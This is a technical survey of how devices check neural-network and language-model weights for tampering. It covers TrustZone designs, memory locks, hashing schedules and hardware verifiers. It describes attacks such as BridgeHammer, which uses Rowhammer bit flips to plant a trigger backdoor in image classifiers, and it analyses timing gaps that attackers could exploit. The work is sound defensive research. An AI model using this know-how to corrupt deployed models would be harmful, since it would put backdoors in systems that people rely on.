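TZ-LLM is mainly a defence against theft. Wang and colleagues devote one sentence to the integrity of the loaded weights, stating that the secure world uses checksums to verify the content that the ordinary operating system returns. They don't name the checksum algorithm, explain where the secure world keeps the reference values or report the check's overhead.

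A cryptographic digest in secure memory would stop a compromised kernel from supplying altered weights, but a cyclic redundancy check might not. Encrypting the weights wouldn't fix this if the encryption works like GCM's, because the attacker could still flip chosen bits and then flip others so that the check passes.

The paper doesn't describe any further check after loading. The weights stay in secure memory while the model generates its answer, and a Rowhammer flip there would affect every later token. The cache makes this worse because the early layers can stay in memory over many requests without being checked again, while weights that TZ-LLM reloads from flash go through the loading check each time.

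Adding a strong check at loading time seems feasible. The board reads flash at about 2 GB per second, and a hash that kept up with this could run while later weights were still loading. Hashing would compete with decryption and computation for the processor cores, so it would still slow inference somewhat.

TZ-LLM also avoids OP-TEE's limit of one core per application by pairing each secure-world thread with a normal-world thread, which the ordinary operating system can schedule on any core. Several cores could then hash different layers at the same time.

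### Per token, per request or per session

The overhead of checking a language model's weights depends mostly on how often the device checks them. For example, a dense model, which uses all its weights for every token, might have 4 GiB of weights and produce ten tokens per second. A typical answer of 300 tokens then takes 30 seconds, and a session consists of 20 such requests.

At 118 MiB per second, a slow software rate from the research on the BridgeHammer attack, one pass over the weights takes 4,096/118 ≈ 35 seconds. Processors with instructions for cryptography are much faster. Naskar timed AES encryption on two of Nvidia's Jetson computers, which have Arm processors. Generating the random-looking bytes for 64 bytes of data took 16.8 nanoseconds on the AGX Xavier and 12.1 on the newer AGX Orin, or 3.8 and 5.3 GB per second. At these rates, a pass takes 1.1 and 0.8 seconds:

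| Frequency of check | 118 MiB/s | AGX Xavier, 3.8 GB/s | AGX Orin, 5.3 GB/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every token | 2.9 hours per answer | 5.6 minutes per answer | 4.1 minutes per answer |
| Every request | 35 s per answer | 1.1 s per answer | 0.8 s per answer |
| Every session | 1.7 s per answer | 0.06 s per answer | 0.04 s per answer |

The two faster rates are for encryption, not hashing. A real check would take longer because AES-GCM also has to compute the tag and the processor has to fetch the weights from DRAM. However, TZ-LLM gave a similar result, decrypting 8,137 MB in 0.89 seconds. At that rate, 4 GiB would take about half a second.

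Checking the weights for every token is impractical at all of these rates. Even with an extremely fast hash function, a separate check would at least double the memory traffic, because the device would have to read all the weights once to check them and once to use them. The model in the example already reads 43 GB per second. Checking the weights as they are read for the computation would avoid the second read, but the check would have to keep up with 43 GB per second, eight times the AGX Orin's encryption rate.

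A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its weights for each token. If each group of weights had its own digest, the device could check only the groups it needs. This would reduce the work per token, but the check would still require reading about as much data as the computation itself.

Checking once per request is realistic on a processor with cryptographic instructions. It would add about 3% to a 30-second answer on the AGX Orin. At the slow software rate, it would more than double the waiting time. The percentage increase would be larger for short answers, because the check takes the same time regardless of the answer's length.

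Less frequent checks give an attacker more time. At roughly five seconds per flip, as in the Rowhammer experiment described earlier, an attacker could flip about six bits during one answer and 120 during a session. Six well-chosen flips can do serious damage to some networks. A check after each answer, like ModelShield's, would find these flips before the device releases the answer, while a check at the start of a session would miss them.

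### Checking every read in hardware

A circuit between memory and the processor can verify weights on every read, and therefore for every token. In *SILK*, Qi, Jiang and colleagues (2026) designed one for accelerators that run language models with low-precision weights, mostly 4 bits each.

Conventional tags add memory traffic. Small blocks need many tags, while large blocks make the accelerator wait longer before it can use the data. SILK stores most of its check bits in the weights. It groups weights into 256-byte units of 512 weights and changes the lowest bits of some weights so that each unit satisfies a secret 36-bit condition. The software that prepares the model adjusts other weights to offset most of the error. On the 4-bit models tested, this raised perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, by less than 0.4% on average.

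In the fastest setting, the accelerator can start computing with a unit once that unit and the next one have passed their checks. An altered unit then has about a one in a billion chance of getting through, even if the attacker is allowed 64 failed attempts. Every 8 KiB of weights also has an ordinary 128-bit tag. The circuit keeps results on the chip until this tag matches, so the accelerator can work on data before the final check without releasing anything that depends on altered weights.

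In simulations of reading all the weights of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, SILK added 0.41% to the execution time, while a comparable design with separate tags added 1.95%. SILK's checking circuit was 28% larger. Both timing results suggest that checking every read can add little execution time, but only with hardware that existing TrustZone devices don't have.

### Checking a few layers at intervals

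*AttestLLM* (2025) reduces the work on existing processors by checking only a few randomly chosen layers at a time. A timer in the TEE starts each check, and the TEE resets the device if the check fails. The model itself runs in the normal world.

AttestLLM looks for a watermark, a hidden pattern that the developer has built into the weights, rather than comparing digests. The watermark can show that someone has replaced the model, but a few flipped bits may not damage it. Hashing the selected layers instead would detect any change in them.

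Locking the memory can also make infrequent checks safer against a software attacker. SecDeep and VeCoDI hash the weights once and then lock the memory so that the normal world can't change them.

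## SecDeep and VeCoDI: hash once, then lock the memory

A device needs to re-check its weights only because something may have changed them since the last check. If the secure world verifies the weights once and then stops all other software from writing to them, later checks should find the same bytes. Locking the memory takes much less time than repeated hashing. It also stops an attacker who changes the weights between checks and restores the originals before each one.

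### The case for locking

In *CASU*, De Oliveira Nunes, Jakkamsetti and colleagues (2022) make this argument for the program code of small microcontrollers. By the time a check finds a change, the device may already have run the altered code. Malware can also install itself, do its work and restore the original code between two checks, and the second check will pass.

Checking at every inference shortens this interval but doesn't eliminate it. CASU instead prevents the change. It adds a small circuit alongside the processor that monitors the address of every write. If anything other than the trusted update program writes to the protected memory, the circuit resets the chip. The circuit also monitors direct memory access (DMA), which lets other hardware on the chip write to memory without going through the processor. The owner can still install new software, because the update program accepts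 any version with a valid authentication tag. The software cannot change between updates, so the device doesn't have to hash it.

De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues also describe an earlier design, RATA, that allows writes but records the time of the last one. A check then covers only this 32-byte record instead of the whole memory, and it reveals a change even if the attacker has undone it. Checking a neural network this way at every inference would take almost no time.

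CASU and RATA both need extra circuits in the chip. SecDeep and VeCoDI lock the memory with TrustZone, which many devices already have.

### How SecDeep hides the model from the kernel

Liu, Garcia and colleagues (2021) designed *SecDeep* to protect a user's data, such as camera images, and the integrity of the network that processes it. They assume the attacker controls the normal world's operating system. The model is public, and its provider supplies a digest of the authentic version. Their prototype ran on a HiKey 960, a development board with a Mali graphics processor (GPU), using OP-TEE and the ARM NN inference library.

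ARM NN has 232,000 lines of code, and running a network on the GPU took up to 821 MB of memory, far too much for a typical secure world. SecDeep therefore splits the library so that the secure world runs only the code that handles the values of the user's data. The code that parses the model and configures the GPU stays in the normal world, and so do the weights.

SecDeep protects this part of the normal world by controlling the kernel's page tables:

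1. When the device starts, SecDeep makes the page tables read-only.
2. When Linux needs to change an entry, it has to call firmware at the processor's highest privilege level.
3. The firmware goes through the page tables and refuses any change that would give the kernel access to the protected memory.
4. SecDeep also removes or intercepts the instructions with which the kernel could switch to a different set of page tables.

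The weights remain in ordinary DRAM, but the kernel has no address through which to write to them.

A check from the secure world needs this kind of page-table control against a compromised kernel. However, Liu and colleagues only describe checks for access to the protected memory. The kernel might leave the real weights alone and redirect the inference library to an altered copy elsewhere, and they describe no check for that.

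Another limitation is that page tables restrict only the processor. SecDeep stops the operating system from controlling the GPU and the protected sensors, but Liu and colleagues don't discuss DMA by other hardware, such as a USB controller. A complete lock would have to cover DMA by those devices too.

### Who compares SecDeep's hash

The secure world hashes both the normal-world code and the model. It also compares the digest of the code in memory with a reference digest supplied by a modified compiler.

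The procedure for the model is less clear. According to the main description, the secure world computes the model's digest and puts it in a buffer that normal-world code can read but not change. When the model loads, the normal-world code checks that buffer to see whether the integrity checker has verified the model. In this description, SecDeep does not verify the model against its hash inside the TEE. But in the sample code that Liu and colleagues print, the secure-world part loads the model and immediately calls a function named "hash_verify".

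Under either reading, code outside the TEE reads the result and decides whether to continue. A compromised kernel can't easily exploit this, because it can't change that code or the buffer. It would still be safer for the secure world to decide. The secure world takes part in computing every layer, so it could start only once the digest matched.

The prototype hashes the model with MD5, an old function for which researchers can produce two different files with the same digest. A dishonest supplier could prepare two such models, submit the harmless one for inspection and later replace it with the other. An outsider would have to make a model that matches the digest of an existing one, and nobody knows a practical way to do that. Liu and colleagues mention SHA-3 as suitable for the provider's digest, and it would prevent both attacks.

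ARM NN also converts the model into its own internal format after the check, so re-checking the weights later would require a second digest, computed from the converted model.

### SecDeep's costs

Liu and colleagues report a trusted computing base of 1,015 lines, with 901 in OP-TEE and 114 from ARM NN. But they also list 2,601 lines that they wrote in OP-TEE and Arm's trusted firmware, and they don't explain the difference. Both figures are far smaller than 232,000, but neither includes the rest of OP-TEE and the firmware. The code outside the TEE still affects the answer, and although hashing it shows that nobody has changed it, it may contain bugs.

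SecDeep took three to five times as long per inference as an unprotected GPU. SqueezeNet, a 5 MB image classifier, took 240 ms instead of 51 ms. Most of the extra time went to switching between worlds and encrypting the user's data whenever it left the secure world. A system that protected only the weights could avoid most of this overhead.

Liu and colleagues measured the integrity check separately, but only at loading. It added less than 4% to the loading time of five models between 5 and 66 MB, and less than 7.8% for two models of 103 and 138 MB. No model took longer than 12.5 seconds to load, so the check always added less than a second. They did not measure how much the page-table checks slow down other programs, although any program that makes Linux change its page tables would have to wait for these checks.

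For the GPU results, Liu and colleagues had to simulate secure access to the GPU because the Mali driver is not fully open source. This obstacle is common. Moon, Kim and colleagues (2025) note in *ASGARD* that running whole networks in a TEE with an accelerator requires substantial changes to closed-source software. The SecDeep experiments measured speed and energy use but did not include attacks on the lock.

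### VeCoDI: a lock that opens during inference

Kiri, De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues (2026) built *VeCoDI* for single-core microcontrollers. It keeps part of a model secret and lets a remote party verify that a result came from that model. Microcontrollers have no virtual memory, so an attacker can't use page tables to redirect the network to altered weights.

On these chips, the secure world can change which memory regions are secure while the device is running. VeCoDI uses this as its lock:

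1. **Provision.** At the factory, the secure world stores a hash that identifies the inference code and the model.
2. **Create.** At the start of a session, the secure world hashes the code and model in memory and looks for the result among its stored hashes. If it finds a match, it marks the memory Secure, which shuts out the normal world. It then decrypts the secret part of the model into RAM.
3. **Execute.** For each inference, the secure world checks a signed request, turns off interrupts, marks the memory Non-Secure and calls the inference code.
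4. When the code finishes, the secure world erases its working memory, marks the code and model Secure again and turns interrupts back on.
5. **Destroy.** At the end of the session, the secure world erases the secret weights and releases the memory.

The secure world makes the memory Non-Secure for the inference so that the inference code runs without the secure world's privileges. A bug in that code might produce a wrong answer, but the code cannot read the device's keys. Other normal-world software can't access the memory during the inference, because there is only one core and nothing can interrupt the inference.

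However, DMA can access memory without the processor. VeCoDI blocks DMA transfers from the normal world while the memory is Secure, but the memory is Non-Secure during the inference. Kiri and colleagues do not explain what would stop a transfer that began before the inference from reaching the memory then.

VeCoDI was tested on a board with a Cortex-M33 processor running at 110 MHz, using a 76 KB version of the image classifier ResNet with its last three layers encrypted. The hardware blocked attempts from the normal world to read the secret weights and to write to the protected flash. The secure world also rejected a replayed request, a request beyond the permitted number and a false model identifier.

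| Step | When it happens | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Authorize (set who may use the model) | When permissions change | 457.03 ms |
| Create | Once per session | 76.57 ms |
| Execute | Every inference | 1161.76 ms |
| Signed proof | Every inference, if requested | 230.38 ms |
| Destroy | Once per session | 2.64 ms |

Running the same network without the lock took 1160.93 ms, so opening and closing the lock added 0.83 ms, or 0.07%. With a real camera, the difference was 0.85 ms. These figures probably leave out the time spent checking signed requests, because the design Kiri and colleagues compared against also authenticates requests.

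VeCoDI adds 1,523 lines of code to the secure world. Running the whole network there would add 34,865 lines, mostly from the inference library. The model also wouldn't fit, because it takes 76 KB and the board has 64 KB of secure memory.

The main practical drawback is that each inference leaves the device unable to respond to interrupts for more than a second. That may be fine for a camera that classifies an occasional image, but not for a controller that also has to react to a motor or a safety switch. Kiri and colleagues suggest that an existing technique for proving execution with interrupts enabled could remove this restriction, but they have not built it into VeCoDI.

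### The interval between hashing and locking

In the published algorithm for Create, the secure world hashes the code and model first and marks the memory Secure a few lines later. If normal-world software could run between these steps, it could change the weights after they were hashed. The secure world would then protect the altered weights for the whole session.

Kiri and colleagues mention turning off interrupts only for Execute. They don't explain in the main text or the appendices what protects the interval in Create, so its protection depends on how they configured the secure world's software.

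Kiri and colleagues built VeCoDI on Trusted Firmware-M, the open-source secure-world software for Arm microcontrollers. Its threat model includes normal-world interrupts that suspend secure code on single-core chips. Tahir, an engineer at the chip maker NXP, asked about this on the project's mailing list in August 2025 and was told that these interrupts can suspend a secure service and that build options control this. In a change to the software titled *SPM*, Zhang and Toth-Pal added an option that holds back normal-world interrupts while secure code runs. Kiri and colleagues do not say whether they used it.

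If the option was off, an attacker who controlled an interrupt handler might be able to make the change. They would have to alter the inference code or the unencrypted layers, which are in flash that the normal world can write to until Create locks it. None of the published tests covered this.

Trusted Firmware-M normally avoids the problem by copying data into secure memory before checking it. If VeCoDI did this, it would lose the advantage of keeping unencrypted layers in flash, where they take up no RAM. It would be simpler to mark the memory Secure before hashing it, which should take no longer because the secure world can read secure memory.

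*Offline Model Guard*, by Bayerl, Frassetto and colleagues (2020), already uses the safer order of locking the memory before hashing it. It runs on the same HiKey 960 board as SecDeep, where turning off interrupts on one core would not stop the others. The system takes one core away from Linux and sets TrustZone's memory controller so that only this core can access a chosen block of memory. The secure world then hashes the block. The other cores can keep running Linux throughout.

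The hash in Offline Model Guard covers the inference code but not the weights. The weights arrive encrypted, and the device decrypts them inside the locked block. The device could detect altered weights only if the vendor encrypted them in a mode that also produces an authentication tag.

Newer Arm processors may make this kind of lock easier to build. Arm's Confidential Computing Architecture lets a running device create a protected region called a realm. *GuaranTEE* (2024) describes an image classifier that runs entirely inside a realm, with an overhead of 1.7 times the number of instructions. That figure comes from a simulator, so it doesn't show how long an inference would take on a real chip.

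### Locking compared with rehashing

VeCoDI's timings allow a direct comparison between locking and rehashing on the same chip. If the device repeated Create at every inference, it would need an extra

76.57 / 1161.76 ≈ 6.6%

For a session of n inferences, the added time in milliseconds is

locking: 76.57 + 2.64 + 0.83n

repeating Create: 76.57n

For ten inferences, which together take almost 12 seconds, locking adds about 88 ms and repeating Create adds 766 ms. Locking saves nothing for a single inference, because the device has to hash the model once anyway.

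The 6.6% is a rough upper limit on what rehashing would add, since Create also decrypts the secret layers. Create took 19.32 ms with 5 KB of secret weights and 76.57 ms with 39.5 KB, or about 1.7 ms for each additional kilobyte. Extrapolating to zero secret weights leaves about 11 ms for everything else, including hashing the rest of the code and model. A check that only hashed would therefore probably add between 1% and 6.6%.

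This adds little overhead because the network is small and mostly convolutional. Locking helps much more with a language model, where hashing all the weights for every token is impractical.

### Signed proofs of a result

Locking also makes it possible to prove to someone else that a particular model produced a result. A hash of the weights cannot show this, because a compromised kernel could let the check pass and then report an invented answer.

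In VeCoDI, the secure world starts the inference code and receives its output directly. If the requester asks for a proof, the secure world signs the output together with the inference code, the model's identifier, a request counter, the run's settings and the model owner's public key. The signing key never leaves the secure world. The recipient checks the signature and compares these values with the expected ones. The counter stops an attacker from presenting an old result as new.

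The inference code reads the camera itself, so the proof also covers how the device obtained the image. The recipient doesn't need to see the image, which may be private. If the device resets partway through, it produces no proof.

Signing takes 230.38 ms, about a fifth of the inference time. Kiri and colleagues suggest that a tag made with a shared secret key could reduce the signing time, but every recipient would then need the key and could forge results. They propose that only the model provider hold the key and check proofs for everyone else.

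The proof does not show whether the weights have been altered. Its model identifier comes from records the secure world held before the session, and the secure world does not hash the weights again before signing. If a bit in the weights flips after Create, the device will still produce a valid proof that attributes the altered model's answer, even a wrong one, to the original model.

A developer could fix this by hashing the weights after each inference and signing only if they still match. The hash would take at most about 77 ms, much less than the signature. The secret layers would need their own reference digest, made from the decrypted weights, because hashing the encrypted copy in flash would not reveal a flipped bit in the copy in RAM.

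### Changes that do not need write access

A memory lock blocks forbidden reads and writes, so it doesn't stop Rowhammer, lasers or electromagnetic pulses, which flip bits without a forbidden read or write. CASU would not reset the chip after such a flip, and RATA would not record a change, because both work by monitoring writes.

SecDeep is exposed to Rowhammer because it leaves the weights in ordinary DRAM. An attacker who controls the kernel also knows which physical addresses their own programs use, which makes it easier to find memory next to the model. At the earlier rate of about five seconds per flip, 20 flips would take under two minutes, and a phone may keep a model loaded for hours. The BridgeHammer attack corrupts weights between loading and use.

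VeCoDI's microcontroller has no DRAM, so the concern is fault injection rather than Rowhammer. Kiri et al. exclude fault injection and other physical attacks from their threat model. They argue that these attacks need separate countermeasures, and cite research on glitching attacks that defeat the protections of TrustZone microcontrollers. De Oliveira Nunes et al. and Bayerl et al. also exclude physical attacks.

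That is a common assumption in this field, but some products cannot rely on it. In *Physical attack mitigation in Trusted Firmware-M*, Ban and Hu explain that level 3 of PSA Certified, a security certification for connected devices, requires protection against physical attacks, explicitly including undetected manipulation of memory contents.

### Which protection for which attacker

The better choice depends on how the attacker can change the weights:

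| Attacker | Hash once, then lock | Rehash at every inference | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaces the model before it loads | Detects the change | Detects the change | Lock, because it is faster |
| Controls the operating system | Prevents changes | Misses weights restored before the check | Lock |
| Writes to memory by DMA | Prevents changes if the lock covers DMA | Misses weights restored before the check | Lock that covers DMA |
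| Uses Rowhammer from an ordinary program | Misses the flips | Detects lasting flips | Rehash |
| Flips bits in memory with a laser or pulse | Misses the flips | Detects lasting flips | Rehash |
| Controls the operating system and can flip bits | Misses the flips | Misses weights restored before the check | Both |

Locking the memory without rehashing suits a microcontroller in a locked cabinet with a network connection that attackers might exploit. Rehashing is more useful on a server that runs strangers' programs on a trusted operating system, which is closer to the situation ModelShield addresses. A phone needs both if its owner is worried about a compromised kernel, since malware that controls the kernel can also hammer memory.

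Locking the memory simplifies the repeated check. The secure world doesn't have to stop the other cores during the scan, because they can't write to the weights. It also doesn't need to choose blocks at random or hide when it scans. SATIN took these precautions against malware that restores the original bytes, but restoring a particular bit with Rowhammer is very difficult.

The secure world could therefore hash a different tenth of the locked weights at each inference, in a fixed order. A flip in one part just after its check could affect up to ten answers before the next check of that part found it. If even one wrong answer would be harmful, the secure world should hash all the weights after the inference and before it releases the result. On VeCoDI's board, the lock and a full check at every inference would add less than 7% in total in a long session.

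## BridgeHammer: weights corrupted between loading and use

A device that hashes its weights in ordinary memory reads them twice, once to check them and once to run the network. If a weight changes in between, the check passes and the network uses the altered value. In *BridgeHammer*, Wang, Roy and Fei (2026) corrupted weights at such a moment, after a program had loaded them and just before the first inference. They also built a SHA-256 check against their attack and measured how long the check took.

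### Memory shared with a graphics unit

A separate graphics card has its own memory, and a program copies the weights there before running the network. Many laptops, phones and single-board computers instead have a graphics unit on the processor chip, which uses the same DRAM as the processor. The program can skip the copying and pass the graphics unit the address of the weights. This saves time and memory, but anyone who can corrupt the processor's DRAM can also corrupt the weights that the graphics unit reads.

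Wang and colleagues used a desktop computer with an Intel Core i7-8700 processor, 8 GB of DDR4 memory and Intel's OpenVINO inference library. The program loads the weights, compiles the network for the GPU, binds the weights in memory to the compiled network, and starts the first inference.

The attacker runs an ordinary program on the same computer, with no permission to write to the weights and no access to the GPU. They know the model, which is public, and have already mapped the vulnerable memory cells. They cause certain weights to be stored in those cells, then flip bits with Rowhammer after the binding and before the first inference. The flips make the network misclassify images that contain a trigger pattern, as in Roy and colleagues' earlier attack. Every inference uses the corrupted weights until the victim program reloads them.

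The attack makes the strong assumption that the attacker can follow the inference program's progress and suspend it during the hammering. Linux normally allows this only if the attacker's program runs under the same user account as the inference program or has special privileges. Running the inference program under its own account should therefore block the attack in this form.

### Six corrupted networks

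Wang and colleagues attacked three image classifiers, each with 8-bit integer and 32-bit floating-point weights. The networks sort small pictures into ten classes. Attack success is the share of images with the trigger that received the attacker's chosen label:

| Network | Weights | Altered pages | Flipped bits | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 8-bit | 18 of 66 | 70 | 90.5% | 82.8% | 89.7% |
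| VGG-16 | 8-bit | 130 of 3,657 | 319 | 92.0% | 91.5% | 90.1% |
| ResNet-50 | 8-bit | 342 of 6,599 | 1,513 | 90.9% | 87.3% | 84.4% |
| ResNet-20 | 32-bit | 52 of 265 | 359 | 91.3% | 85.0% | 90.0% |
| VGG-16 | 32-bit | 78 of 14,905 | 496 | 93.3% | 85.9% | 90.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 32-bit | 250 of 23,678 | 1,701 | 96.1% | 85.1% | 88.7% |

On average, the attack succeeded on 88.9% of images with the trigger, and accuracy on clean images fell from about 92% to 86.3%. An operator who tested a few hundred clean images would probably notice the 11-point drop on the 32-bit ResNet-50, but not the half-point drop on the 8-bit VGG-16.

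The flip counts include unwanted flips in the same pages, which the attacker allowed for when choosing where to store the weights. Wang and colleagues report that every chosen page ended up in the intended place and that the expected flips occurred each time. They give the hammering time only relative to the smallest network, so it is unclear how long the program was suspended or whether an operator would have noticed.

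Wang and colleagues tested only one computer. Nvidia's Jetson boards, which have Arm processors, also share memory between the processor and the graphics unit, but they leave those boards to future work.

### A hash just before the first inference

As a defence, the developer computes a SHA-256 digest of the weights in advance. The program hashes the weights again after binding them, immediately before it starts the inference. If the digests differ, the program cancels the request before the GPU can use the weights.

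| Network (8-bit weights) | Size | Median time | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 262 KiB | 2.42 ms | 106 MiB/s |
| VGG-16 | 14.3 MiB | 111 ms | 129 MiB/s |
| ResNet-50 | 24.3 MiB | 206 ms | 118 MiB/s |

The rates in the last column, which are the size divided by the time, are low for a desktop processor. Carpent, Eldefrawy and colleagues hashed data nearly as fast on a small Arm board, the ODROID-XU4, taking about 0.9 seconds for 100 MB (*Temporal Consistency of Integrity-Ensuring Computations and Applications to Embedded Systems Security*, 2018). A better-optimised program could probably hash the weights much faster on the Intel chip.

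The check runs only once, when the program deploys the model. Repeating it before every inference would be practical for ResNet-20 but would limit ResNet-50 to fewer than five inferences per second. The check also runs in the ordinary inference program, without a TEE, so a software attacker who controls the kernel could skip it or replace the reference digest.

Wang and colleagues claim only that the check can detect lasting corruption introduced during the attack they evaluated. It would miss any flip made after the check, whether before or after the first inference starts. An attacker who can suspend the program before the check can presumably also suspend it just afterwards, but Wang and colleagues did not test this.

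### How long each weight goes unchecked

Even if inference starts as soon as the hash is finished, there is still a gap between checking a weight and using it. The program hashes the first weights well before the last ones, and the network doesn't read the last ones until near the end of the inference.

Suppose that hashing takes time H, inference takes time I, and both go through the weights in the same order at a steady pace. A weight at fraction x of the way through is hashed at time xH and read at time H + xI, so its gap is

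G = (1 − x)·H + x·I

For the 8-bit ResNet-50, H is 206 ms. Wang and colleagues don't give the inference time, but if it were 30 ms, the gap would be 206 ms for the first weight, 30 ms for the last, and 118 ms on average. Hashing in reverse order changes the formula to x·(H + I). The first weight's gap would then fall to zero and the last weight's would rise to 236 ms, but the average would still be 118 ms.

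Hashing each layer just before it runs shortens every layer's gap. With 50 layers of equal size, the longest gap in the example would be about 4 ms, and the total hashing would stay the same. However, the program would have to stop between layers, whereas OpenVINO sends the whole network to the graphics unit in one call.

### Before, after or on both sides

A device can hash the weights before the network runs, afterwards, or both. The letters mark when a weight might change:

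```
A  | first check |  B  | network runs: C |  D  | second check |  result released
```

At D, the network has computed its result but the device has not yet released it. The table shows whether each arrangement detects the change before the result is released:

| Weight changes | Check before only | Check after only | Both checks | Both checks, but restored before the second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
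| A: before the first check | Detected | Detected | Detected | Detected by the first check |
| B: between check and use | Missed | Detected | Detected | Missed, and the answer may be wrong |
| C: while the network runs | Missed | Detected | Detected | Missed, and the answer may be wrong |
| D: after the result | Missed | Detected, although the answer is unaffected | Detected, although the answer is unaffected | Missed, but harmless |

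In the last column, an attacker who changed a weight at A restores it only after the first check has covered it. If they restored it earlier, the inference would use the correct weight.

If the device can check the weights only once per inference, it should do so afterwards, because that check detects every change that lasts. BridgeHammer's flips last, so a check after the first inference would have found them even if the attacker had suspended the program after an earlier check. Adding a check before the inference catches a weight that was already wrong and that the attacker restores during the inference. It also lets the device skip the inference when the check finds damage.

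Neither arrangement detects a change made after the first check and undone before the second. As discussed for ModelShield, undoing a Rowhammer flip in time looks very difficult, but a software attacker can easily restore a weight. In *Tamper-Proofing with Self-Modifying Code*, Morse and Kozsik (2026) acknowledge the same limit for programs that repeatedly check their own code.

### A test that no repeated hash can pass

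The problem has a formal definition in research on remote attestation, in which a server asks a device to prove what is in its memory. De Oliveira Nunes and Rattanavipanon (2020), in *On the TOCTOU Problem in Remote Attestation*, define it as a game:

1. The server chooses a starting time t₀.
2. The attacker gets full control of the device's software and can run the checking routine whenever they like.
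3. At a later time, the server sends a fresh random number.
4. The attacker wins if the device returns an answer that the server accepts, even though the memory differed from the expected contents at some moment since t₀.

A system is secure if no attacker with realistic computing power has more than a negligible chance of winning. An attacker can always beat a system that only hashes the current contents, by altering the memory and restoring it before step 3. For neural network weights, the relevant period is from the network's first read to its last.

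Checking more often doesn't solve this unless the attacker has no time to act between checks. De Oliveira Nunes and Rattanavipanon calculate what that would require on a small microcontroller. Hashing 4 KB takes 3.6 million clock cycles, about half a second. If the fastest attack needs one million cycles, the application can run for at most one million cycles between checks, so its share of the processor's time is less than

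1 / (1 + 3.6) ≈ 22%

Checking at random times doesn't help either, because the longest interval between checks would still have to be shorter than the attack. Protecting weights this way would require stopping the network repeatedly during an inference so the device could rehash all of them.

The 2020 paper's own solution is RATA, described earlier, which records the time of the last write. *TOCTOU Resilient Attestation for IoT Networks (Full Version)* (2025) extends the idea to networks of devices, each of which reports when its memory last changed. The 2020 paper's definition covers only program memory, so it would include a microcontroller's weights if they were stored in that memory, in flash, but not if they were in RAM. The definition also assumes that the attacker cannot induce hardware faults, which excludes Rowhammer.

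### Locks that match the check

A lock can prevent a software attacker from changing the weights between loading and use, but only if it covers the right period. Carpent and colleagues work out when the memory contents match the digest under different locks. Without a lock, the digest may correspond to contents that the memory never held all at once.

If the device locks all the memory at the start and releases each block after hashing it, the digest describes the memory at the start of the hashing. If it instead locks each block as it hashes it, the digest describes the memory at the end, and remains accurate for as long as the device keeps those locks in place.

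A device that checks the weights before inference should therefore lock each block when it hashes it and hold every lock until the inference finishes. Carpent and colleagues note that locking blocks one at a time can miss malware that erases itself during the scan. This matters less for weights, because if corrupted weights are restored during the scan, an inference that starts afterwards reads the restored values. A device that checks after inference should lock all the weights before the inference starts, and can release each block once it is hashed.

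On an Arm development board, locking 16 MB of memory took at most 9% as long as computing an authentication tag over it. With memory pages of 1 MB or larger, locking and unlocking added less than 0.1% to the total time. Like the other memory locks, these locks don't stop Rowhammer.

### What an attacker can do in the gap

A shorter gap barely hinders a software attacker. Code running on another core can overwrite a few weights in less than a microsecond, and an attacker who controls the kernel can also delay the inference for as long as they want.

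The length matters much more for Rowhammer, because the attacker has to cause a flip within one refresh period, typically 64 ms. In BridgeHammer, between 64 and 114 microseconds remained before the inference would have started. At about 50 nanoseconds per activation, that allows at most 2,300 activations, but a flip in DDR4 memory takes around 10,000.

Suspending the program means the attacker doesn't have to rely on luck to time the flips. The attacker could instead start hammering before the check and hope that the flip happens just after it. A flip at a random moment in a 64 ms period would have about a 1 in 600 chance of falling in a gap of 0.1 ms. The smallest network in the experiments needed 70 flips across 18 pages, and any flip that came too early would reveal the attack.

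A gap as long as one inference is more useful to the attacker. In 30 ms, the attacker can activate a row up to 600,000 times, enough to flip bits in many memory chips. Lin and colleagues measured a refresh period of about 22 ms for the memory on an Nvidia graphics card. That leaves less time for each attempt, but they still flipped bits in that memory. A gap of several seconds gives the attacker time to attack one row after another.

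A clock can reveal that someone has suspended the program. Morse and Kozsik's programs measure how long their own checks take and treat an unexpected delay as tampering. This works only if the attacker can't control the clock, because otherwise they could replay readings from a normal run. On a TrustZone processor, the secure world could use its own timer and hash the weights again if the network started more than a millisecond after the check. This would help against BridgeHammer's attacker, but not against one who controls the kernel and doesn't need to suspend the program.

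An attacker with physical access can time a laser or electromagnetic pulse to hit the memory while the network is running. With a probe on the wires between memory and processor, they can also let the hashing program read the correct bytes and alter them only when the network reads them. This second attack never changes the weights in DRAM, so hashing them before and after the inference doesn't detect it.

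### Verifying each block as the processor fetches it

The gap disappears if the device checks the same bytes that it uses. A circuit on the processor chip, such as SILK's, can do this by verifying each block of weights as it arrives from DRAM. The verified bytes stay on the chip until the network has used them. If the chip discards a block and fetches it again later, it has to verify that block again.

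*Towards Secure and Efficient DNN Accelerators via Hardware-Software Co-Design* (Xuan, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways of doing this. In the conventional method, every 64-byte block has an 8-byte authentication tag, made with a key that never leaves the chip. The circuit fetches the block and its tag, recomputes the tag and checks that the two tags match. Fetching the tags adds 8/64, or 12.5%, to the memory traffic.

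Each block also has a version number that increases with every write, to prevent rollback. The version numbers are in DRAM too, so the chip protects them with a tree of hashes. Each level covers the one below, and the root stays on the chip. Verifying a block can require fetching several levels.

A neural network accelerator reads and writes its data in a predictable order, so an earlier design called MGX can calculate the version numbers on the chip and needs no tree. Inference never changes the weights, so one version number is enough for the whole model, provided that each block's tag covers that number and the block's address.

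Xuan and colleagues simulated 13 networks on a server accelerator and a phone accelerator. Where the table gives a range, it covers the averages for the two chips:

| Method | Fetched in addition to the data | Extra memory traffic | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modelled on Intel's SGX, 64-byte blocks | Tags, version numbers and tree | 28–30% | 21–22% |
| MGX, 64-byte blocks | Tags | About 13% | About 11% |
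| Xuan and colleagues | Almost nothing | 0.12% or less | Negligible |

With 512-byte blocks, the extra time fell to 6–8% for the SGX method and 3–4% for MGX. But larger blocks can make the accelerator fetch and verify data it doesn't need. The figures include traffic for inputs and intermediate results as well as weights.

Xuan and colleagues avoid most of the traffic by combining the tags of all the blocks in a layer with XOR. The chip then needs only one short tag per layer, or one for all the weights, and can store it internally. The combined tag doesn't depend on the order of the blocks, so each block's tag has to cover its address, layer and position in the layer to detect swapped blocks.

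With one tag for the whole model, the chip can't finish checking the weights until the end of the inference, so it must withhold the result until then, as ModelShield does. Unlike ModelShield, it checks the exact bytes that the network uses, so an attacker can't avoid detection by restoring the weights afterwards.

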